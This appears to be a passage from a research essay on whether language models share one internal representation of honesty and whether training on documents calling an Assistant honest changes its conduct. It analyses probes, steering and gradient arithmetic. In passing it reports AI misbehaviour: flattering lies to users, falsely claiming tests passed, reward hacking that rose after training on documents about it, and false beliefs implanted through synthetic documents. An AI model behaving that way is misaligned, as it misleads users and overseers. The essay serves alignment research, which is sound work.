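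A direction derived from statements may represent truth. One derived from instructions is closer to sincerity or candour, though it could equally represent obedience to an instruction. Neither kind of data usually includes statements that are true but misleading, so neither can show that a model distinguishes the Assistant's remark about yesterday's tests from a frank answer.

### Whether the directions agree

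If "honesty" picks out one representation, directions from different data sets should point roughly the same way, and a probe trained on one set should work on another. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false example above every true one scores 0.

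In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, and found little agreement among the probes. Probes for three sets of factual questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5 (1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles). Even the best combination of six probes did worse on the seventh task than a probe trained for it.

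But Azizian and colleagues labelled each example by whether the model's own answer was correct. A wrong answer in arithmetic is usually a sincere mistake, which isn't dishonest. Their result suggests that models don't have a single signal for getting things wrong, and it wouldn't be surprising if mistakes in long division looked different inside a model from gaps in its knowledge of biology. The result provides little evidence about whether models have a single signal for lying.

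Poulis and colleagues also studied the truth of statements the model reads, and found that whether one direction represents it depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Apparently the early direction depends on whether the sentence contains a "not", and the model separates truth from negation only in later layers. Some earlier disagreement about truth directions may therefore come from researchers choosing different layers.

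They also found that, even at better layers, truth directions carried over poorly to statements that require the model to count, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the resulting direction was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement, though differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions. So a model seems to represent a sentence's truth differently when it has to judge the sentence than when it only reads it in passing. This gives reason to doubt that a passing mention of honesty in a document activates whatever the model uses to judge honesty.

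*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives more support to the idea of a single direction. It found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it tested, and probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on short question answering. If that pattern holds, results from small models understate how unified the concept is in large ones.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer the best reconciliation so far. They built data sets for five types of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true) and in ethics, where the "true" examples are acceptable conduct. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. The model apparently represents truth in a story much like truth in the world, so such a direction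 should mark Iago's claim as false. But a direction that also separates decent acts from indecent ones may represent something broader than truth, perhaps being right in general.

The same probes failed on lies told to please the user. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography in which the user claimed a doctorate and stated a different answer. They kept the cases where the model gave up its original answer and agreed. Probes from the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these cases. This failure matters most for value words because the word "honesty" is supposed to distinguish the honest answer from the one that pleases the user.

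Still, a probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each one, including the flattering lies. So there is a direction common to all of them, although nobody would find it from a single data set. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for one kind of truth but were near chance on the rest, and directions that worked for some kinds but not others. They conclude that general and specific directions coexist.

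They also explain why the plain cosine exaggerates disagreement. Suppose activations consist of three numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the other two with variances of 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 5, 0) and another (1, 0, 5). Their cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04, so they look unrelated. But the second and third numbers hardly vary, and the two probes give nearly the same score to every text. Weighting the comparison by how much the activations actually vary,

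$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances, gives 0.998. In their experiments this measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe transferred, against 56 percent for the plain cosine. Azizian and colleagues' small cosines are therefore weak evidence of separate representations. The failed transfers in the same experiments are better evidence.

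It is less clear whether the general direction affects what the model does. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B along the specific directions raised the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average (about 5 percent in odds), while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7 percent). Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones that a probe can find but the model never uses. They also note that it includes flattery, which is irrelevant to factual questions, so the quiz may not be a fair test of it. The effects are too small to establish either explanation.

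Training can also separate the directions in this family. Probes trained on factual, logical, definitional and fictional truth scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. A developer who adds value documents after a model has learned to be agreeable may be working with a less unified concept than the base model had.

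The definition of dishonesty also matters. Natarajan and colleagues wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception and compared the resulting probes in Gemma 2 9B. The probe for white lies behaved much like those for exaggeration and evasion, with correlations of at least 0.84. The probe for overt lies fell into a separate group with those for partial truths and concealment, where the average correlation was 0.53. In this one model, partial truths seem closer to overt lies than white lies do, which roughly matches a strict account of candour. A bigger problem is that the probe from the standard pair of instructions flagged many innocent requests to write stories as deceptive.

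There is only indirect evidence that a value word picks out the same representation across languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that a model's representations of the same fact in different languages grew more alike up to the middle layers, then diverged as the model moved toward output in a particular language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that models store facts in similar layers whatever the language, and that the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch can be blended with little loss of accuracy. Both results concern facts, so they don't guarantee a shared representation of honesty. That could be harder to achieve because the words themselves don't match in meaning. French speakers, for example, can call a fair price *honnête*.

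### Does the choice of prompts make the direction?

A sceptic can say that when researchers contrast "pretend you are honest" with "pretend you are deceptive", the direction they find reflects only the two sentences they wrote. It would then not be evidence about any concept the model had already learned.

The evidence partly supports the doubt that a value word picks out one representation. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in how well they detected deception, while the choice of facts in the replies accounted for 2.5 percent. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0 percent for the instructions. At worst, a probe detects only that the word "honest" is in the prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes the instruction's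 tokens from the probe's training data because the label would make detection trivial. This helps, but attention can still carry information about the word into the reply.

We can write the direction from the $i$-th pair of prompts as $d_i = c + e_i$, where $c$ is common to all the pairs and $e_i$ is specific to that pair. Suppose $c$ has length 1, each $e_i$ has length 2, and all of these are at right angles. Any two directions then have a cosine of only 0.2, and the sceptic is right that prompts dominate each of them. But in the average of 16 such directions, the prompt-specific part shrinks to length 0.5, and the average has a cosine of 0.89 with $c$. Prompts can therefore have a large influence even when there is a real common concept, and using many dissimilar prompts reduces that influence. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives a small example, in which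 the directions for lies a model told on instruction and lies it told unprompted became more alike once the researchers removed the direction for the setting.

Averaging doesn't help if every pair shares the same flaw. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so ally data alone can't show which one a probe has learned. In a Gemma model trained to lie to every rival, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals. Like the developer whose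 2,000 conversations fit both honesty and approval, the researcher needs cases where the two possibilities differ. Jayabahu stated the secret bit in the prompt, so even the successful probe may have read a copy of it.

Testing a direction on a benchmark that somebody else designed gives a stronger reply to the sceptic. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) derived honesty directions from its own scenarios and tested them on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes. Llama 3.3 70B was honest in 53.6 percent of cases without steering and in 75.5 to 81.2 percent with three versions of steering. A direction that captured only quirks of the original prompts would be unlikely to produce that improvement. The gains were smaller on questions about statistics, and because MASK measures sincerity, an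 Assistant that misled people with carefully chosen true statements could still score well.

Even if steering along a direction changes how honest a model's outputs are, that direction may not be the only one that works. Some changes to the activations have no effect on later layers. If the second of two numbers has no effect, steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 7) gives the same result, though the two vectors are almost at right angles. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small steering changes. They also extracted truthfulness vectors by two methods. The cosine between the vectors was −0.32 in one model and 0.08 in another, yet the outputs were almost the same. This comparison is informative only to the extent that the vectors changed the outputs, since two vectors with no effect would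 also give matching outputs. The mathematical result doesn't depend on the comparison, and it implies that finding different directions for honesty doesn't prove that a model has different concepts of it.

The influence of prompts matters in practice to a developer because a value document is also a context, and she chooses what it says. If she writes about honesty only in connection with factual questions, the word may activate mainly the representations that serve factual questions, which failed on flattering lies. To cover lies told to please, she would probably have to write about users who want to hear that their business plan is good. Using the word "honesty" still spares her from explaining what a lie is, but she has to list the situations in which the Assistant might tell one.

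## What a training step on a sentence about honesty changes

For value documents to work, training on sentences about honesty has to change what the model's representation of honesty connects to. We can work out by hand how one training step changes a single layer. The result shows what reading a sentence about honesty and giving an honest answer must have in common for training on the sentence to affect the answer.

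### One step on one layer

Take a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, $y = Wh$. Suppose the model is reading a value document, has reached "The Assistant is", and has to predict "honest". The list $h$ holds the activations that enter the layer at that point, and $y$ is the layer's output. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the output, so that $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as $y_i$ rises. Since $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}h_j$, a small increase in the weight $W_{ij}$ raises $y_i$ by $h_j$ times as much. The gradient for that weight is therefore $g_i h_j$, and for the whole table it is $g h^\top$. Plain gradient descent moves every weight against its gradient, with a step size $\eta$:

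$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, g h^\top$$

Later, a user asks the Assistant whether it ran the tests. Different activations, $h'$, enter the same layer, and the output is now

$$W_{\text{new}}h' = Wh' - \eta\, g\,(h^\top h')$$

so the training step has changed it by

$$\Delta y' = -\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,g$$

The dot product $h\cdot h'$ measures how much the two sets of activations overlap. The output moves in the same direction as it did for the sentence in the document, and the overlap determines how far.

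Whether this makes the Assistant more honest depends on what later layers do with the output. Let $u$ list the rates at which the log-odds of "No, I didn't" over "Yes, they all passed" rise with each number in $y'$. Those log-odds then change by about

$$u\cdot\Delta y' = -\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,(u\cdot g)$$

This is a product of two overlaps, one between the inputs $h$ and $h'$ and one between the output directions $u$ and $g$. If either is zero, the sentence has no effect on the answer.

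For example, let $\eta = 0.1$, $h = (1, 2, 0)$, $g = (-2, 1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 0, 1)$, and consider two possibilities for the activations when the Assistant answers.

| $h'$ when the Assistant answers | $h\cdot h'$ | Change in output | Change in log-odds of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 4 | (0.8, −0.4, 0) | +0.8 |
| (2, −1, 3) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

An increase of 0.8 would raise the chance of the honest answer from 20 percent to about 36 percent. Real training steps are far smaller, but there are many of them.

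Even when the inputs overlap, the effect of the training step depends on $u$. If $h'$ is still $(2, 1, 1)$ but $u$ is $(1, 2, 0)$, then $u\cdot g = 0$, and the output changes without affecting the choice between the two answers. If $u$ is $(-1, 0, 1)$, the log-odds fall by 0.8, so training on a sentence that calls the Assistant honest makes it more likely to lie about the tests.

Each token in a document adds its own term, so the total change is $-\eta\sum_t (h_t\cdot h')\,g_t$. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) describes a layer trained by gradient descent as a memory that stores every training input with its error signal and weights each error signal by how similar its input is to the current one. A passage in which the Assistant admits it hasn't checked something may well overlap more with the question about the tests than the bare sentence "The Assistant is honest" does.

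The inputs could also overlap for reasons unrelated to honesty. If all activations share a large common component, $h\cdot h'$ will be positive whatever the model is doing, and training will push every output in the same direction. This may partly explain what Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In many cases where fine-tuned models had generalised surprisingly far, fine-tuning had in effect added one constant steering vector, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly produced the same generalisation. A constant push towards honesty would affect the Assistant's answers, but it would also make the con men in the model's stories more truthful.

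### The last layer and the layers before it

In the last layer, the output $y$ is the list of scores for the next token. Each token's entry in $g$ is $p - 1$ if the token is correct and $p$ otherwise, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the correct token is "honest" and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, its entry is −0.98.

Whether the answer starts with "No" or "Yes" depends on the difference between their scores, so $u$ is 1 for "No", −1 for "Yes" and 0 for everything else. $u\cdot g$ is then the probability of "No" minus the probability of "Yes" after "The Assistant is". Both probabilities are close to zero because neither word fits there. A step on the last layer therefore has almost no effect on whether the Assistant gives the honest answer, however similar the activations are. If the activations overlap, the step mainly makes the Assistant more likely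 to use the word "honest".

Any effect on conduct must come from changes in earlier layers. For such a layer, $-g$ is the direction in which its output should move to make the word "honest" more likely, and $u$ is the direction that favours the honest answer. These directions overlap only if later layers respond to some common pattern both when they produce the word and when they choose the answer. So even the premise about training depends partly on the model using the same representation to read and to act.

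### How far the calculation carries over

Ren and Sutherland derived a formula with the same structure for a whole network. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study why models refuse harmless requests. When a model trains on input $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities of its answers to another input $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

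Here $G$ is the gradient of the loss at the final scores, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. $K$ compares the two inputs by how each weight affects their scores, and for a single linear layer it reduces to $h\cdot h'$. The formula omits a remainder that grows with the square of the step size. It applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because later tokens depend on the ones the model has already written. It can therefore describe a "Yes" or "No" answer, but it can't directly describe an admission in the fourth paragraph of a progress report.

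Over many steps, $K$ can change too. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that $K$ stays almost constant in very wide networks with very small steps, but that in general a network's "notion of 'similarity' evolves" during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found $K$ relatively stable in an experiment with handwritten digits. For language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far a fine-tuned model departs from this kind of approximation, assuming the model stays close to the pretrained one. That assumption is more plausible for a short fine-tuning run than for midtraining on billions of tokens.

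Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately, and its first step depends only on the sign of each gradient. In the example above, this replaces $h = (1, 2, 0)$ with $(1, 1, 0)$ and $g$ with $(-1, 1, 0)$. The activations $(2, -1, 3)$, which had no overlap with $h$, have an overlap of 1 with its replacement, and the log-odds of the honest answer rise by 0.1. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to Adam in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. In their experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved as the theory predicts when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word.

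The gradient also shrinks as training succeeds. Once the model gives "honest" a probability of 0.9, the entry for that token in $g$ has gone from −0.98 to −0.1. The change that lowers the loss fastest therefore leaves less gradient to drive other changes.

### Four ways to predict "The Assistant is honest"

A model can lower its loss on this sentence in at least four ways:

- It can store a fact about what people say of the Assistant, much as it might learn that advertisements call a margarine "the healthy choice".
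- It can make the word "honest" more likely in this type of text, such as company descriptions of AI products.
- It can move its model of the Assistant towards the honest characters it has read about.
- It can shift its concept of honesty towards what the Assistant already does. If the Assistant flatters users, the model may start to treat flattery as compatible with honesty.

The argument about value words depends on the training step moving the Assistant towards honest characters. If the step only stored the sentence as a fact or made the word "honest" more likely, it would be harmless but useless. Shifting the model's concept of honesty would do damage, because the word "honest" in later documents would then point to the wrong thing.

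Training on the sentence alone tends to move the model's representations of both the Assistant and honesty. Suppose the score for "honest" is $a\cdot b$, where $a$ represents the Assistant and $b$ represents honesty. The gradient of the score with respect to $a$ is $b$, and with respect to $b$ it is $a$, so raising the score moves each vector towards the other. One reason to mix ordinary web pages into the training data is that they should limit how far $b$ moves, since they contain the word "honest" in thousands of contexts unrelated to the Assistant.

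A developer could try four tests to find out which change occurred. The table gives the expected result of each test if only one change occurred.

| What changed | "Honest" after "The gardener is" in similar text | The model says people can believe the Assistant | The Assistant admits it skipped the tests | The model calls a flatterer honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored fact | No change | More often | No change | No change |
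| The word's probability | More likely | No change | No change | No change |
| The Assistant's character | No change | More often | More often | No change |
| The concept of honesty | Little change | More often | No change | More often |

Only the test of conduct distinguishes a change in the Assistant from the other possible changes. Measurements inside the model could support that test. If the Assistant has changed, its activations should extend further along an honesty direction extracted before training. If the concept has changed, extracting the direction again from stories about other people should produce a different one.

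Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed comparable tests for facts in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt didn't mention it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked what it actually believed. The model mostly continued to treat the false claims as true, except for ones that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. So training on documents that state a claim can also change how a model responds to prompts that don't mention it.

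Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 paraphrases of one text with 40,000 documents generated from many different prompts. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it substantially improved performance on the indirect tasks. Training on paraphrases of "The Assistant is honest" might likewise produce a model that correctly answers direct questions about the Assistant's honesty but is otherwise little changed.

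### From "is honest" to "acts honestly"

Even if the model stores "The Assistant is honest" as a fact, it still has to infer that the Assistant will admit to skipping the tests. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that doesn't appear in the context. His example is a model that names who won the Nobel Prize in Literature the year Taylor Swift was born, without first writing down the year.

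In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models learn correct and false inferences of this kind through the same process. They invented names and paired five facts with five implications. In one data set the pairs were real, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The other four arbitrarily paired cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music. The training data stated the fact for every name but the implication for only a fifth of the names. For the remaining names, the researchers checked how highly each model ranked the implication among ten candidate answers, where 0 is the top rank.

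For the real pairs, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13 in all five models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models also learned many of the arbitrary pairs. A model that ranked the five colours above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 2. Of the 20 averages for arbitrary pairs, 17 were below 2. Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.19 for the wrong languages, but Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55 on the same task, about what a random order of all ten candidates would give. Four training names for each pair could be enough for a model to learn the association.

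To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. The layer has two tables of weights, the value and output matrices, whose product determines which answers a name makes more likely. Theorists often simplify the model by treating this product as one table. The simplified model can express the same functions, but gradient descent finds a different solution. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with two tables got the unseen implications right.

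A small example shows the reason. Let 1 mean that a trait holds, and leave open whether the Assistant gives honest answers:

| | Another honest character | The Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Described as honest | 1 | 1 |
| Gives honest answers | 1 | $x$ |

If training favors the table with the smallest sum of squares, which is $3 + x^2$, it sets $x$ to 0. The Assistant's description then implies nothing about its answers. But if training favors the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is low when a few patterns account for the whole table, it sets $x$ to 1. The nuclear norm is 2.24 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 1$, where both columns follow the same pattern.

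Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent favours a small sum of squares in the one-table model and a small nuclear norm in the two-table model. As a result, the one-table model gives the right implication no advantage over the wrong ones. The two-table model scores the right implication above the wrong ones by at least $\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}}$, or 1 if that is smaller, where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of names that appeared with both fact and implication and $m_{\text{test}}$ is the number that appeared with the fact alone. If a fifth of the names are in the first group, the margin is at least 0.5, while the theorem requires a margin of 1 for training examples. The proof keeps the attention weights fixed and covers only this very small model.

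This is the best theoretical support for the claim that a description can carry over to conduct. Pretraining text contains many characters who are described as honest and also act honestly, so a model trained on a description of the Assistant as honest could infer that the Assistant acts honestly too. But in these experiments, the implications were words to predict about a named person. The experiments don't show that the same inference extends to the model's own conduct as the Assistant.

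The theory also predicts unwanted inferences, because what the model infers depends on which traits occur together and not on why they do. If honest people in novels tend to be tactless or easily fooled, training on "The Assistant is honest" could make the Assistant tactless or easily fooled too. Characters like Iago, who is called honest but deceives people, would weaken the link between being described as honest and acting honestly. A developer can counteract both effects by describing an Assistant that is honest, kind and hard to fool, and by including examples of how it behaves.

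### Facts learned in one direction

Because a model predicts each word only from earlier ones, "The Assistant is honest" trains it to get from the Assistant to honesty, not from honesty to the Assistant. As a result, models trained that "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. The gradient calculation suggests why. The step makes B more likely on inputs whose activations overlap with those for A. A question that starts from B has different activations and needs a different answer, so the step may change the model's answer to it very little.

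*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always produce a valid question. "The Assistant is honest" doesn't imply that whoever is honest is the Assistant. A fair reverse question would give the model a list of AI systems and ask which ones the documents described as honest.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes that models fail to reverse facts because of the order of the words in training, not because they don't understand inverse relations such as "parent of" and "child of". Its controlled experiments used facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. When the training data included both orders, the models were almost equally accurate in both directions.

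This limitation weakens the value-word argument less than it might seem to. When the Assistant starts an answer, the model needs to get from the Assistant to honesty, and from honesty to what honest speakers do. "The Assistant is honest" provides the first link, and "An honest speaker admits when she hasn't checked" provides the second. "Honesty is a trait of the Assistant" is less useful on its own because it trains the model to predict the Assistant from honesty. Writing documents in both orders is easy. But in a conversation, the Assistant's turn opens with a marker, not the words "The Assistant", so the first link helps only if the activations at the marker overlap with those at the words.

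### "The Assistant does not lie"

Negated sentences are a better test of whether training teaches the meaning of a sentence or only a word in it. "The Assistant is honest" and "The Assistant does not lie" describe nearly the same conduct, but the second trains the model to produce the word "lie".

Suppose the activations after "The Assistant does" are $c$, and adding "not" changes them to $h = c + n$. If $c$ and $n$ are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1, the dot product of $h$ with itself is 10, and its dot product with $c$ is 9. A training step that makes "lie" more likely after "does not" therefore also makes it more likely after "does", with 90 percent of the effect on the output. Training on other sentences about what the Assistant does can reverse this, but a document made up mostly of denials contains few of them.

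Model editing, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another, has this problem in an extreme form. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on two chat models. Some edits stated that a person's mother tongue was English, for example, and others that it was not English. The researchers then had the model complete "The mother language of this person is" or "is not". With MEMIT, one of the methods, Llama 3 8B completed the sentence with the word from the edit at these rates on one data set:

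| | Completes "is" | Completes "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit says "is English" | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| Edit says "is not English" | 81.5% | 97.8% |

An edit that denied the claim therefore made the model assert it in four cases out of five. On one of the four data sets, this happened in only 43.6 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues also asked the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, to judge whether the edited statements were true or false. After MEMIT edits, it completed 93.4 percent of the sentences with the new word but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements correctly. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tried to improve how models handle negation by editing negated facts into them, and concluded that this doesn't solve the problem.

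Much of the failure probably occurs because these methods change how a layer responds to the activations at the last token of the person's name. That token comes before "is" or "is not", so its activations are identical in both sentences. Ordinary training changes the response at every position, including "not", so the model can learn the difference.

Some failures occur without editing, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, represented the truth of negated statements about cities and countries but didn't answer accordingly. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but OLMo 2's answers reflected the difference only weakly, and Apertus tended to give the reverse answers. A probe trained on simple statements also scored the negated ones the wrong way round, so the direction it found seems to represent whether the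 city and country belong together, regardless of "not". Supervised fine-tuning corrected both models' answers. A developer who adds value documents before fine-tuning may therefore be training a model that represents "does not lie" correctly but doesn't yet use the negation reliably. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) also found that models trained to handle one pattern of negation failed to generalise to others.

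Slocum and colleagues tested denials of whole documents by putting a notice at the top of each synthetic document that it was meant to make language models believe something false. Another version of the notice also listed the false parts. Neither version had much effect on whether the model came to believe the claims, except for the most absurd ones. The models could identify the documents as false when asked, but they apparently didn't use that ability during training. It also made little difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none, although Evans lists evidence from other work that models absorb claims from reliable sources more readily.

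Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false beliefs when they trained the model on conversations whose prompt contained the false claims and an instruction to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer showed the beliefs. The researchers suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role, not its ordinary beliefs. The loss may also have been low from the start, and the gradient small, because the prompt already contained the claims. But the longer notices also summarised the claims and didn't prevent the beliefs, so low loss can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, a value document that presents honesty as a role the Assistant has been told to play may affect the Assistant only while it is playing that role.

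The closest test involving a value used documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* presents preliminary work in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that said Claude never does this, without demonstrating the behaviour. In the largest model of one series, reward hacking fell from 4.7 to 3.5 percent of responses, so the model had learned more than the documents' wording. Yet reasoning about how to get a high reward rose from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to documents which argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. If they are right, the model learned the documents' claims fairly accurately, including one that the developer should have left out.

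## Whether reading and acting use the same representation

A language model reads and writes with the same weights. Activations pass through the same layers when it processes a document about honesty and when it writes an answer as the Assistant. The model could still use different representations to understand honesty and to be honest, because a network with thousands of dimensions has room for one pattern that tracks honesty in a novel and another that affects what the Assistant claims about its own work. Whether models keep the two separate is an empirical question, and "the same representation" can mean several things.

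### Four strengths of sharing

| Strength | What a researcher would find |
|---|---|
| Detection | A probe fitted on text about honest and dishonest people also separates the Assistant's honest answers from its lies |
| Steering | Adding a direction found in such text makes the Assistant's answers more honest |
| Self-attribution | The model represents the Assistant itself as honest, and not only other people in the text |
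| Training transfer | Training on text about honesty makes the Assistant's answers more honest |

The value-word argument depends on training transfer, because the developer plans to train the model on documents rather than attach a probe or steering vector to it afterward. Detection doesn't guarantee transfer, since the Assistant's answers may not depend on what the probe detects. Self-attribution doesn't guarantee it either, since the model may represent the Assistant as honest only while reading about the Assistant.

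Successful steering looks like better evidence, but it can also come apart from training. Suppose one number, $s$, measures how far the activations extend along the honesty direction, and later layers write more honest answers as $s$ rises. An earlier layer computes $s$ as a weighted sum of three inputs. One is active in documents, one in conversations, and one whenever the text concerns the Assistant:

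| | Document | Conversation | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value document | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The Assistant's turn | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Steering can add 1 to $s$ during the Assistant's turn, and the answers become more honest. Suppose instead that a training step raises $s$ by 1 in the value document. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the three weights rise by 0.3, 0 and 0.1. In the Assistant's turn, $s$ then rises by only 0.1, and it wouldn't rise at all if the two texts had no input in common. Steering changes $s$ directly, while training on documents changes the weights that compute $s$, so the inputs shared by the document and the conversation limit how much carries over.

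Training could also transfer without a shared representation of honesty. If the documents quote many honest answers by the Assistant, the model may just learn to write such answers, as it would from demonstrations. In that case, better behaviour after training wouldn't show that the word "honesty" had pointed to a concept the model had already learned. Evidence from inside the model therefore matters even though the developer only wants to change behaviour.

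### Judging an answer and giving one

Psychologists who study language treat comprehension and production as related but distinct abilities. A person may know that "There is no king of France" is the right reply to "How old is the current king of France?" and still start guessing an age when asked unexpectedly. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) looked for the same gap in 14 language models. The models produced answers and judged answers on the same items in three tasks: rejecting a false assumption in a politically sensitive German prompt, choosing between words such as "the" and "a" in a German story, and completing a logical conclusion.

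Many models were much better judges than speakers. The gap was widest for false assumptions, where Mistral-7B hardly ever rejected the assumption in its own answers to one set of prompts but judged answers with moderate accuracy. Sieker and Zarrieß also compared the two abilities item by item, using

$$\Delta = P(\text{produces correctly}\mid\text{judges correctly}) - P(\text{produces correctly}\mid\text{judges incorrectly})$$

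If a model gave a good answer to 40 percent of the items it judged correctly and 35 percent of those it misjudged, $\Delta$ would be 0.05, and knowing whether it had judged an item correctly would barely help predict whether it answered that item well. They found that correct judgments didn't reliably predict correct answers.

The gap between judging and answering seems to count against the idea that a model acts on what it understands, since letting a user's false belief stand is close to a lapse in candour. But judging was easier in the task about false assumptions, because the judging prompt stated the assumption, whereas a model answering the user had to notice it unaided. Only three models took part in that task. Even a real gap would be compatible with a single representation that other pressures override, such as a habit of answering the question as asked.

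Behavioural tests also cannot always separate the two abilities, as Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found in *Reading Without a Reader*. Suppose a recognition test checks whether the model gives the right word a higher probability than a wrong one. A model that would write the right word as its first choice already gives that word the highest probability, so it passes automatically. No model can therefore produce the right word and fail the recognition test, whatever happens inside it. Sieker and Zarrieß avoid this problem by using different prompts for the two roles, but then the prompts also differ in difficulty.

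Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, held the text fixed instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B write short poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. They then put the same tokens after a different request to write the poem, or after a request to rate it. Across several wordings of each request, the probabilities differed by 0.035 on average between requests to write and requests to rate, about 1.8 times as much as between two requests to write. Four other models showed the same pattern. The gap was largest at the start of the poem, and part of it may only reflect that a poem is less likely to follow a request for a rating. Asking the model to rate a poem rather than write it therefore affects how it processes identical words, but the effect is modest, and the experiment doesn't show which concepts are involved.

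### Emotion directions taken from stories

The most detailed evidence from inside a model is about emotions rather than values. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "loving", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They then ran the model over the stories. To get one direction per word, they averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at each story's 50th token, subtracted the mean over all the emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

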